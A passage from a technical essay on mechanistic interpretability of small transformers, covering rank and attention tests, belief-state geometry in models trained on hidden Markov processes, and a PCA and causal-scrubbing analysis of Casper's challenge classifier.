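$$o_i - \big[v_2 + A_{i1}(v_1 - v_2)\big] = \sum_{j \ne 1,2} A_{ij}(v_j - v_2) ,$$

where the sum covers every token except the two delimiters. The error is small if little attention leaks, but also if the content tokens' value vectors resemble $v_2$ or their differences from it cancel. Apart from these cases, the test rules out a value-output matrix of rank two, since sharing a plane doesn't put the outputs at the right points in it.

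Someone who has saved the outputs but not the attention weights can still check that the points lie on the segment between $v_1$ and $v_2$. This test is weaker than checking for an exact match with the prediction, because any output that matches exactly is also on the segment. It detects content tokens whose value vectors lie off the segment, if they get enough attention. For example, a token that attends only to itself and has the value vector $(3,-1,0)$ fails because its output is on the line through $v_1$ and $v_2$ but has a coordinate of 1.5, which is outside the segment. The original self-attending tokens pass, because all three points are between the ends.

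### Changing a content token

If a token attends only to delimiters, changing another content token should hardly affect the attending token's output. A researcher can test this by replacing one content token, keeping the attending token and the delimiters the same, and comparing how much the output changes with how much the hypothesis allows for attention leaking to content tokens. Taking replacements from outside the original sample also tests whether the low rank came from a narrow choice of inputs.

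This would not expose the self-attending tokens, whose outputs don't depend on the others. Replacing the whole receiving token doesn't help either, because it changes the token's query, so the output can change under both explanations. To distinguish them, we can replace only the receiving token's value vector and keep its attention weights fixed. If the first token attends to itself, giving it the value vector $(1.8,0.2,0)$ moves its output there from $(0.2,1.8,0)$. If it attends only to delimiters, its output stays the same.

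After the first layer, a new content token may also change the separator's value vector, so it is safer to replace value vectors only inside the head under study. Replacing a whole value vector is also easier to interpret than changing only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace.

The table shows which rivals each test can rule out, leaving aside exact coincidences and cancellations.

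| Rival explanation | Principal angles | Coordinates from attention weights | Points on the segment | Replacing a value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-output matrix of rank two | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Content value vectors in a different plane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens that attend to themselves, as in the counterexample | No | Yes | No | Yes, for the receiving token's own vector |
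| Sample that varies in only two ways | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Attention to content tokens with near-zero value vectors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new vector is not near zero |

### Attention maps that are easy to read and misleading

An attention map can't identify the mechanism on its own, even though the coordinate test depends on attention weights. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show why in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They trained transformers on bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types with a limit on nesting depth. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs the type of the last bracket still open. The obvious mechanism is a head that attends to that bracket.

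Their main theorem concerns two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a model can predict optimally at every length only if the opening and closing brackets of each matched pair make equal and opposite contributions to the second layer's attention output, ignoring the part that layer normalisation removes. Otherwise, the contributions from enough inserted matched pairs would outweigh that of the bracket still open, even though these pairs don't change the right answer. For a suitable choice of embeddings, value matrix and MLP, the corresponding condition on the attention scores is also sufficient.

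The cancellation depends on attention weights and value vectors together, so many attention patterns can produce it. Even uniform attention works if there is a starting token and a causal mask. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and the models reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

Ordinary training usually didn't produce the obvious mechanism either. The researchers trained two-layer, one-head models from 40 random starting points on sequences with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the models got at least 97 per cent of closing brackets right on sequences like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not pick out the last open bracket. On one test sequence, the squared difference between two models' attention matrices averaged 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random matrices. Fixing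 the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, in one simple encoding, reduced the average difference to 0.24, so the variation in attention patterns depends partly on how constrained the architecture is.

The misleading attention maps came from models trained to copy their input. A one-layer model with over 90 per cent accuracy seemed to attend only to closing brackets. In a four-layer model with over 96 per cent accuracy, one layer seemed to attend to closing brackets and another to avoid one type of bracket. These patterns are easy to describe but don't explain copying, because a closing bracket elsewhere in the sequence doesn't show which token is at the current position. The residual stream already contains that token, so the model doesn't need attention to copy it.

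A head can pass a rank check even if the network doesn't use it for copying. With two types of bracket and no position encoding, a first-layer head that attends only to closing brackets has just two value vectors to average. Its outputs would have rank two, lie in the predicted plane and match the coordinates predicted from the attention weights. The claim about where the head attends would be correct, even if the network could do all its copying without the head.

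## Predicting the shape and dimension before looking: transformers trained on hidden Markov models

Many mechanisms can produce the same number of dimensions. A theory is much easier to refute if it also predicts, before anyone examines the network, where the vector for every possible input should lie. The best examples come from small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, because probability theory determines what an ideal predictor of such sequences must track.

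### Belief states and the shape they make

A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. The main example here is Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens (0, 1 and 2), each matched to one state. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability $\alpha$, and each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$.

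A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. For Mess3 it consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. With $N$ hidden states, the triangle becomes a simplex, its equivalent in $N-1$ dimensions. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row vector, and $T^{(z)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting token $z$, Bayes' rule gives the next belief state:

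$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

Before any tokens appear, each state has probability 1/3. When $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, one 0 raises the probability of the matching state to 0.6, a second raises it to 0.735, and a third to 0.788. This probability never passes 0.818, however long the run of 0s, because the process may always have just changed state. When plotted, the belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal, a figure that contains smaller copies of itself, because each new token maps the whole set to a smaller, distorted copy.

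In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next token would contain this fractal. They trained a four-layer model with a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3, then used linear regression to find the projection of the final layer that best reproduced the belief states. The projected points formed the predicted fractal, which emerged gradually during training.

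The match is probably not exact. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, repeated the experiment with 16 models and trained them ten times longer. The regression error kept falling, roughly as a power of the number of training steps. But in a single run that continued to 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network passed nearest to the ideal figure on its way to converging on a close but different one. A finite transformer cannot compute the exact belief states, so a test of this theory needs a tolerance, as the delimiter check does.

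### What one attention layer can build

Bayes' rule handles one token at a time, and each update depends on the result of the last. An attention head instead adds up value vectors from all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a network could build under this constraint. Their formula starts from the belief state before any tokens and adds a separate correction for each one:

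$$r_d = \Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big] .$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $Z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each bracket is the change in belief that $Z_s$ would cause if it were the only token observed.

In Mess3, older tokens count for less, at a rate that depends only on $x$. Suppose a token shifts the three probabilities by $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, which must sum to zero. After one more step of the hidden process, the first shift becomes

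$$(1-2x)\,u_1 + x\,(u_2 + u_3) = (1-3x)\,u_1 ,$$

and the other two shrink by the same factor. A token $n$ places back therefore has $(1-3x)^n$ times the effect of the latest one.

With the values used above, the factor is 0.55. After two 0s, the formula gives the matching state a probability of $0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747$, close to the 0.735 from Bayes' rule. After ten 0s, it gives 0.924, while Bayes' rule gives 0.818, because the formula adds the same correction for a repeated token however strong the belief already is.

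The formula also predicts a fractal, but it differs from the true belief geometry. Each new token multiplies the old total by $1-3x$ and adds one of three fixed vectors, which point to the corners of a triangle. The figure therefore consists of three smaller copies of itself. If $x$ is 1/6, the factor is one half and the figure is the Sierpiński triangle. Changing $\alpha$ changes the shape of the true belief geometry, but it only resizes the predicted figure, or turns it over when $\alpha$ is below 1/3. Both figures are two-dimensional, so counting principal components could not distinguish them.

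### Checking the intermediate representation

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers, one for each pair of $\alpha$ and $x$, with a 64-dimensional residual stream and an MLP of width 256. They ran every possible sequence of up to ten tokens (88,572 in all) through the models and applied PCA to the residual stream at two points. After attention but before the MLP, the activations formed a fractal like the one from the constrained formula. After the MLP, they formed the true belief geometry. The MLP cannot move information between positions, so it must have produced the final figure by deforming the intermediate one.

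The match with the constrained formula was close for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range. This may be because adding separate corrections approximates Bayes' rule best when each token carries little information, as it does when $\alpha$ is near 1/3. Piotrowski and colleagues compared the shapes by plotting them side by side and left measuring the deviations to future work.

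What makes the case much stronger than a similarity between two pictures is that the same theory also predicts the parts from which the head builds the figure:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Attention to earlier tokens falls by a factor of $1-3x$ per step back, whatever the tokens are | Close match |
| Value vectors of the same token are parallel, and the three directions point to the corners of a triangle | Confirmed |
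| A value vector is shorter if the next position gives it more attention | Confirmed: the first position gets the most attention in this sense and has the shortest vectors |
| Token embeddings are parallel to the value vectors, with a specified sign | Parallel everywhere, but with the wrong sign at the first two positions |
| One head is not enough when $x$ exceeds 1/3, but two are | Confirmed |

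Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain the wrong signs.

The prediction about the number of heads is especially informative because it identifies when a network should fail. If $x$ is 0.5, the process leaves its current state at every step. A 0 one place back is then evidence against the matching state now, while a 0 two places back is evidence for it. The factor $1-3x$ is $-0.5$, so the corrections alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. A one-head model trained on this process learned a distorted version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. A two-head model represented the geometry well. One head handled even distances and the other odd ones, and their value vectors pointed in opposite directions.

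The dimension count on its own is less impressive. The formula places the points in a plane, but in the four settings that Piotrowski and colleagues report, the first two components after attention explained only 80 to 89 per cent of the variance. Adding a third raised this to between 89 and 99 per cent. Position may account for some of the remainder, because they measured the residual stream rather than the head's output and their models used learned position embeddings. The theory predicts only that the shape appears under some linear projection, so other directions can hold other information. These models would not meet a strict limit of two dimensions, which would be a stronger claim.

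The ICML version of the study adds multi-layer models. Piotrowski and colleagues report that later layers in these models refine the figure that the first attention layer builds.

### A process for which the formula fails

The Random-Random-XOR process, or RRXOR, emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1, and repeats. It has five hidden states. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started must work out which bits are random, and can reach 36 different belief states while doing so.

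The constrained formula cannot describe a network that does this. In RRXOR, a single earlier bit gives no information about the current hidden state by itself, so its correction is zero. Only the latest bit matters, and the formula therefore allows just two points, one for each value of that bit. But the third bit in each group depends on the previous two together, so an accurate network has to move information about earlier bits even though each is uninformative alone.

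A follow-up project that applied the formula to RRXOR ran into this problem, and also trained a four-layer transformer on the process. In most heads of the last layer, attention still fell with distance, and the value vectors formed loose clusters by token. So both patterns can appear where the formula doesn't predict them. For Mess3, the rate at which attention falls, which the theory derives from $x$, is better evidence.

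Shai and colleagues (2024) had already found that the belief geometry of RRXOR, unlike that of Mess3, could not be recovered from any single layer, only from the residual streams of all the layers joined end to end. Some of the 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next bit, so the final layer can merge them without harming the prediction, and PCA on that layer alone would miss the full geometry. In the joined layers, the distances between representations of the belief states closely matched the theoretical distances between those states ($R^2 = 0.95$). They matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$), so the network was representing more than the next-bit prediction.

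### Ten dimensions or 242

A dimension count is more useful when competing theories predict very different numbers. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built such a test from five independent processes, three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. A Bloch Walk's state can be described with three numbers, but the process has no equivalent hidden Markov model with finitely many states. At each step, they combined the five processes' symbols into one of 432 tokens, whose label did not reveal the symbols it combined.

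The joint hypothesis is that the network tracks the combined state of all five processes. Each process has a three-dimensional state space, so the combined space has $3^5 = 243$ dimensions, and the vectors can vary in only 242 because probabilities must sum to 1. The factored hypothesis is that the network tracks each process separately, in its own two dimensions, and so needs only $5 \times 2 = 10$. When the processes are independent, either representation contains all the information needed for perfect prediction.

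Shai and colleagues compared the variance explained by successive components with the curves implied by the two hypotheses. The joint hypothesis predicts that 135 components are needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance, while the factored hypothesis predicts 10. An untrained network needed about 100. During training the number fell below 10, then rose slightly and settled at 11. The predictions are so far apart that a difference of one component hardly matters here, whereas it could decide the result of the delimiter check.

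The main model had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have held the full joint version. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with up to 480 dimensions, and the models still used the factored form. Models also used it when each process depended on the symbols of the processes before it. Once the tokens are known, the joint belief still splits into separate beliefs about the five processes, so the factored form loses no information.

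However, the final layer could have a low dimension count even if the network used a joint representation earlier. For independent processes, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The scores that the network must output therefore vary in at most 12 dimensions, two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk, and any accurate network could drop everything else by the last layer. The token embeddings, at the other end of the network, provide a second check. They had about 12 non-negligible singular values, the number expected if the network assigns separate directions to the symbols of each process.

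### Testing whether the subspaces are separate

A total of ten dimensions would not prove that each of the five processes has its own two. To find the directions belonging to one process, Shai and colleagues varied its symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed. They subtracted the mean for each fixed combination, pooled the results and ran PCA. If the five subspaces share no directions, their dimensions should add up to the dimension of all the data together. After training, the sum was 14 and the combined dimension was 12, each counted as the number of components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined dimension.

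Matching totals are not enough to show that the subspaces are perpendicular, although the paper treats them that way. Two lines that cross at 45 degrees have one dimension each and span two dimensions together, so their dimensions add up perfectly. The overlap test is better suited to this question. For two subspaces with principal angles $\theta_i$, it computes

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \cos^2\theta_i ,$$

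where $d$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if the larger contains the smaller. The two crossing lines would score 0.5. In the trained network, overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two components of each, which is where the factored hypothesis puts the belief states.

### When separate beliefs cost accuracy

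To test whether networks still learn the factored form when it makes predictions worse, Shai and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, and a noise token is uninformative about all five processes, so the beliefs about them become linked. Keeping five separate beliefs discards those links.

At every noise level, the models' activations first dropped to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When $\varepsilon$ was 0.05 or less, they stayed close to the factored form. At higher noise levels, the models gradually used more dimensions and predicted better, though even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the variance curve remained closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

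Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring. The early collapse fits that account, but it could also arise if training makes the largest improvements first, since separate beliefs provide most of the benefit at low noise. Recurrent networks, which process tokens one at a time, gave a less clear-cut result. A small one needed about ten components to explain 95 per cent of the variance, while one with 64 dimensions needed about 16.

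### Fitted and unfitted projections

These studies use two kinds of projection, PCA and regression. PCA is the more demanding test because it chooses its directions from the activations alone, whereas regression uses the predicted belief states to fit the projection that best reproduces them.

| Result | Method | Fitted to the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief geometry in Shai and colleagues (2024) | Regression | Yes |
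| Error over training in Farrugia-Roberts | Regression | Yes |
| Intermediate and final fractals in Piotrowski and colleagues | PCA | No, apart from slight rotations in some cases |
| Dimension counts and overlap in Shai and colleagues (2026) | PCA | No |
| Shapes of the five belief geometries in Shai and colleagues (2026) | Regression | Yes |

The Piotrowski study rotated the principal components to line them up with directions from the theory. Rotating a figure within its own plane doesn't change its shape, but a rotation that brings in a third component changes which plane the plot shows, and so slightly fits the plot to the theory.

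Regression can succeed even if the predicted figure is a tiny part of what the network represents. Suppose the belief states occupy two directions with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, and something unrelated varies along a third with a standard deviation of 10. The belief states then account for 0.02 per cent of the variance. Regression would give the third direction no weight, scale up the other two and produce a perfect triangle, while a PCA plot would show a line. A good regression shows that the belief states are linearly recoverable. Finding the triangle with PCA, which isn't fitted to the belief states, also shows that they are among the main things that vary. Shai and colleagues (2026) add that regression can recover each of several belief states accurately even if their subspaces overlap, so they needed a separate test for overlap.

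Overfitting is a smaller concern here, because a projection from 64 dimensions to a triangle has 130 parameters, far fewer than the number of sequences. Shai and colleagues (2024) also fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and got a similar error on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

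The shuffled control does not rule out the simpler explanation that the network merely stores the last few tokens. Belief states in Mess3 depend mostly on those tokens, so a regression could recover a rough version of the figure from such a network. Shuffling breaks the connection between tokens and belief states, so the regression would fail on that network too. Comparing the trained network with earlier stages of training is more informative, because those networks received the same tokens but did not yet show the fine structure.

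PCA, by contrast, can miss a figure that is present but accounts for little of the variance. In the final layer of the one-layer Mess3 models, the first two components explained between 71 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the settings, although the belief geometry is always two-dimensional. If a PCA plot doesn't show the predicted figure, it is therefore reasonable to try regression before rejecting the theory. But a successful regression should then count for less than a PCA plot that had shown the figure without being fitted to it.

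The problem is harder in ordinary language models, where nobody knows the hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity fits a simplex. The fit determines both the shape and its corners, and several features that each respond to a different kind of context can produce a simplex without representing any mixture of beliefs. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 most promising groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples. None of the three comparison groups, made by assigning features at random, passed on either.

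## A worked case: a one-layer classifier explained with two principal components

For the hidden Markov models, theory predicted the figure before anyone ran PCA. PCA can also come first and suggest a mechanistic hypothesis, which must then be tested by other means. A well-documented case is a puzzle that Stephen Casper set in February 2023. Casper trained two networks on labels from secret functions and challenged others to recover the functions and explain the networks. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the aim was to try interpretability methods on problems their users had not chosen for being easy.

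The second network was a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation. It had eight attention heads, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. Its inputs were two numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 112, followed by a constant third token, where it had to output 0 or 1. There are $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs. Casper trained the network on half of them, and it labels 98.6 per cent of the whole set correctly.

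In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023), Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn explained how the network labels most inputs, but they did not recover the function.

### Why the last position suits PCA

The residual stream is usually a poor place to measure what the heads do, but it works here because the third token and its position are always the same. The vector entering the layer at that position is therefore constant, so any variation there after attention comes from the heads. Subtracting the mean removes the constant part.

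The heads' contribution is still complicated, because softmax makes every attention weight depend on both numbers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked for a pattern in the weights and found none. They then replaced each attention weight with its average over all inputs. This fixed-attention model gave the same label as the full model for 92.9 per cent of inputs, and the correct label for 92.7 per cent.

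With the weights fixed, the residual stream at the last position has a simple form:

$$r(a,b) = c + f(a) + g(b) , \qquad f(a) = \sum_{h=1}^{8} m_{hA}\, v^h_A(a) .$$

$m_{hA}$ is the average weight that head $h$ gives to the first position, and $v^h_A(a)$ is that head's value vector for the number $a$. The term $g(b)$ is the same sum for the second position, and $c$ contains everything that doesn't depend on the inputs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call $r$ an "extended embedding" because the model looks up a vector for each number and adds the two.

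After centring, $f$ and $g$ could each span up to 112 dimensions, so together they could fill all 128. This formula therefore doesn't imply that two dimensions will be enough, and if they are, it is because of what the network learned.

### Two directions and an AND rule

When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted the first two principal components of $r$ and coloured the points by the model's label, the classes were already clearly separated. The points labelled 1 filled a corner with two nearly straight edges. Each edge corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and a threshold, so the rule is

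$$\text{label} = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \alpha \cdot r > \tau_\alpha \ \text{ and } \ \beta \cdot r > \tau_\beta .$$

This rule, applied to the points in the plot, reproduces 97.4 per cent of the full model's labels and 97.9 per cent of the fixed-attention model's. The network's final step can draw only a flat boundary between the classes, so the MLP only has to bend the corner until one flat boundary can separate them. A second PCA plot, taken after the MLP, shows that the MLP does this.

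In the fixed-attention model, the filters (as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call the two tests) reduce to lists of numbers. Since $r$ is a sum, so is $\alpha \cdot r$: one number for $a$, one for $b$ and a constant. Suppose $a=40$ contributes 2 to the first filter and $-1$ to the second, and the thresholds are 1 and 0, with the constants left out. If $b=10$ contributes $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the totals are 1.5 and $-0.5$. The second filter fails, so the label is 0. If $b=90$ contributes $-0.7$ and $1.8$, the totals are 1.3 and 0.8, both filters pass and the label is 1. (These numbers are invented, but in the real model larger values of $b$ do tend to raise the second filter.)

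The whole explanation from input to label therefore consists of four lists and two thresholds. It matches 91.5 per cent of the full model's labels. The higher figure, 97.4 per cent, is for the second half of the explanation alone, with each point's position in the plot taken from the network instead of calculated from $a$ and $b$.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe each filter as a rank-one matrix, but its entries have the form $p_a + q_b$, and such a matrix generally has rank two. Subtracting the mean row reduces the rank to one.

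### Equal filter values and added vectors

The first test checked the step from the inputs to the plot. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn picked inputs with the same value on one filter and any value on the other. They predicted these would fall on a line parallel to that filter's edge, and they did. This is reassuring but weak evidence because the result follows from the formula in the fixed-attention model, though a failure would have exposed a mistake in the calculation.

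In the second test, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn added a random 128-dimensional vector to $r$, let the network finish its computation, and checked whether the label changed when the point crossed an edge in the original plot. They also tried vectors along the filter directions. The rule predicted the effect of small additions well, but quickly became inaccurate as the additions grew. They attribute this to the network receiving vectors unlike any that arose in training, for which nothing ensures that the MLP still behaves like an AND gate. That seems right, so the claim should be only that the MLP computes an approximate AND on the vectors that real inputs produce.

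### Causal scrubbing

Their main test, causal scrubbing, avoids this problem by using only activation values that real inputs produce. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research published the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). A hypothesis about a network implies that many changes to its activations shouldn't affect the behaviour it explains. Causal scrubbing makes those changes at random, all at once, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

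The changes are resample ablations of two kinds. If part of an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the researcher replaces it with its value on a randomly chosen input. If a part represents some feature under the hypothesis, the researcher replaces it with its value on another input that has the same feature.

A simpler way to remove something is to set it to zero or to its mean, but this can create activations that the network never normally has. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran into this problem in their companion post on Casper's first challenge, an image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to one kind of image and have a resting level below zero. Setting these neurons to zero therefore raised them above their resting level, and the network classified almost every image as class 1. Zero and mean ablation also remove variation that the network may rely on, even if it doesn't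 matter which input the variation comes from.

To test a claim about a subspace, the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* recommends splitting the activation into its projection onto the subspace and the remainder. If $P$ projects onto the first two principal directions, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is a random one, the network receives

$$r' = P\,r(x) + (I-P)\,r(x') .$$

Redwood Research's results suggest that the full procedure can be demanding. The simplest account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, recovered only 35 per cent of a two-layer model's performance on text where induction tends to help. Allowing for several more connections raised this to 86 per cent. In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, hypotheses about two of the three mechanisms recovered 84 or 88 per cent, depending on the pair, while a hypothesis about all three recovered 72 per cent.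 More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

Few researchers hold their explanations to this standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check a causal claim. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trains models to be easy to interpret, uses mean ablation instead and acknowledges that its circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later wrote that poor scores were part of the reason his team gave up interpretability research.

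### Resampling the principal components

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn rewrote each 128-dimensional vector in PCA coordinates and turned their hypothesis into three claims:

1. Only two directions matter, so the other 126 can take their values from random inputs.
2. Along each of the two directions, only the side of the threshold matters. Any value can replace any other on the same side.
3. The output is the AND of the two filters. If one filter fails, the label is 0 whatever the other does, so the other can take any value.

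For an input with filter values 2 and $-1$ and both thresholds at 0, the second claim allows replacing 2 with 0.5. The third also allows replacing $-1$ with $-3$, because the second filter's value is already below its threshold. The label should stay at 0 after any of these replacements.

| Resampled | Full model | Fixed-attention model |
|---|---|---|
| All but the first two directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
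| All but the first three directions | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| All but two, plus values on the same side of each threshold | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| All but two, plus the first filter where the second fails | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| All but two, plus the second filter where the first fails | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| All three claims together | 94.1% | 88.8% |

Of the three claims, the AND is the best supported. Treating the filters as simple yes-or-no tests lowers the full model's score by 3 percentage points, so for some inputs it matters how far past the threshold a value lies. Making the AND swaps as well leaves the score unchanged at 94.1 per cent.

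The claim that the network uses two directions is approximately right. Keeping a third component raises the score from 97.1 to 99.3 per cent, which closes about three-quarters of the gap to 100 per cent. The network evidently uses this component for a few hundred inputs, but it would be easy to overlook because the first two give such a clean plot.

These swaps can still combine coordinates that no single input would produce together. PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, but they need not be independent.

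### What the percentages measure

One score in the second row is puzzlingly high, at 99.3 per cent. According to the caption for the full model's results, the scores are measured against the correct labels, and the expected maximum is 98.6 per cent, the model's own accuracy. A higher score is possible because random swaps could correct some of the model's mistakes, but to reach 99.3 per cent they would have to correct at least half of them.

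The post's summary instead defines the score as the share of labels that match those of the clean model (the model without any swaps). The maximum is then 100 per cent, which resolves the puzzle. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn scored the image classifier in this way too, so the caption is probably wrong. The caption for the fixed-attention results also looks muddled. It gives 92.9 per cent as the maximum against the correct labels, but that figure is how often the fixed-attention model agrees with the full model. Its accuracy against the correct labels is 92.7 per cent.

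The final result holds under either reading. If 94.1 per cent is agreement with the clean model, the swaps changed 5.9 per cent of the labels, or about 750 inputs. If it is accuracy, the scrubbed model was wrong on 5.9 per cent of inputs and the clean one on 1.4 per cent, so the two disagreed on between 4.5 and 7.3 per cent. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe a loss of "around 4%", which fits only the accuracy reading.

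In other cases, the choice between comparing with the correct labels and comparing with the clean model could decide the outcome. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that should compute the exclusive or of two bits but always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. A false hypothesis claims that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing under that hypothesis replaces the first bit at random, which fixes as many answers as it spoils. The model is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis passes perfectly when measured against the correct labels. But half the outputs have changed, so it fails when they are compared with the clean model's. A model with 98.6 per cent accuracy leaves little room for this kind of cancellation, but it is still better to compare with the clean model.

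Whichever labels are used, a hypothesis that explained nothing would score at least 50 per cent, so 94.1 per cent is less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero. If a share $p$ of the labels are 1, replacing the entire vector with one from a random input leaves the label unchanged with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never below a half. Scores for other pairs of directions would be a useful comparison, like the null models discussed earlier.

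### A second account of the same network

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought the changes in attention from one input to the next were basically noise, which the network had learned to work around. They predicted that the fixed-attention model would make its mistakes near the thresholds, and it did. But almost any small disturbance would first change the classification of the points nearest the thresholds, so this result doesn't show that the changes in attention are noise.

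Rick Goldstein, who spent about a month on the same network, disagreed. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, Goldstein let some heads keep their normal attention and fixed the others at their averages:

| Heads with normal attention | Agreement with the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Two of the eight heads thus account for 6 of the 7.1 percentage points lost by fixing attention. Goldstein proposes that these heads, mainly head 2, carry a noisy copy of $b$ to the last position. Probes on the residual stream there identified $a$ every time but $b$ only 78 per cent of the time. In this account, the network learns a pattern of labels for each value of $a$ (all 0, say, or 0 up to some value of $b$ and 1 after it), but only approximately where the label switches. When everything else that feeds the output was set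 to zero, four hand-picked MLP neurons reproduced 98.7 per cent of the model's labels.

The two accounts conflict less than Goldstein implied in suggesting that, if this one is right and the earlier one wrong, causal scrubbing failed to catch the error. The AND rule describes how the network gets from the residual stream to a label, while much of Goldstein's account concerns how information reaches the residual stream and which neurons read it. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's swaps all take place after attention, so they would give the same scores whether the changes in attention were noise or signal. The accounts do disagree about the heads, and there Goldstein's figures are the better evidence, at least for the claim that the full model's labels depend on head 2. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suspect that a network trained with fixed attention could do just as well, which is a separate question that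 someone could settle by training one.

In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (2023), Goldstein trained a linear probe to predict the model's labels from the residual stream after attention. The probe got only 85.2 per cent right, which Goldstein found surprisingly low given how well PCA had worked. But the AND rule would lead us to expect a low score, because the rule needs two flat boundaries and a linear probe draws only one.

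### The function that nobody recovered

After the challenge ended, Casper published the labelling function. It keeps a running score:

1. Add 3 if $a^2 < 200\sqrt{b}$.
2. Subtract 2 if $b^2 < 600\sqrt{a}$.
3. Round $a^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. Add 5.5 if the score is now below $-3$ and $b < 133 - a$.

The label is 1 if the final score is zero or more. For $a = 40$ and $b = 64$, the first two conditions fail (both sides of the first equal 1,600) and the third step gives $-1$, so the label is 0. Raising $b$ to 65 satisfies the first condition, which brings the score to 2 and changes the label to 1.

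Nothing in the four lists of numbers resembles these steps. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised the labels in compressed form and filled the gaps by interpolation, so it contained no function to find. Goldstein showed that the architecture could compute Casper's function by hand-setting the weights of an even smaller one-layer transformer, with two heads and 30 dimensions, which computed it perfectly.

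The image classifier gave a different result. Its training labels came from a function that labelled an image 1 if it was either very close to or very far from a particular picture of the digit 1. In a PCA plot of one layer, the images lay along the two arms of a V. From this, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out a rule that matched 96.2 per cent of the model's labels, which Casper confirmed. Yet the resampling score was 93 to 94 per cent, about the same as for the transformer. The score measures how well an explanation fits the network, so it can be equally high whether or not the network learned the function behind its training data.

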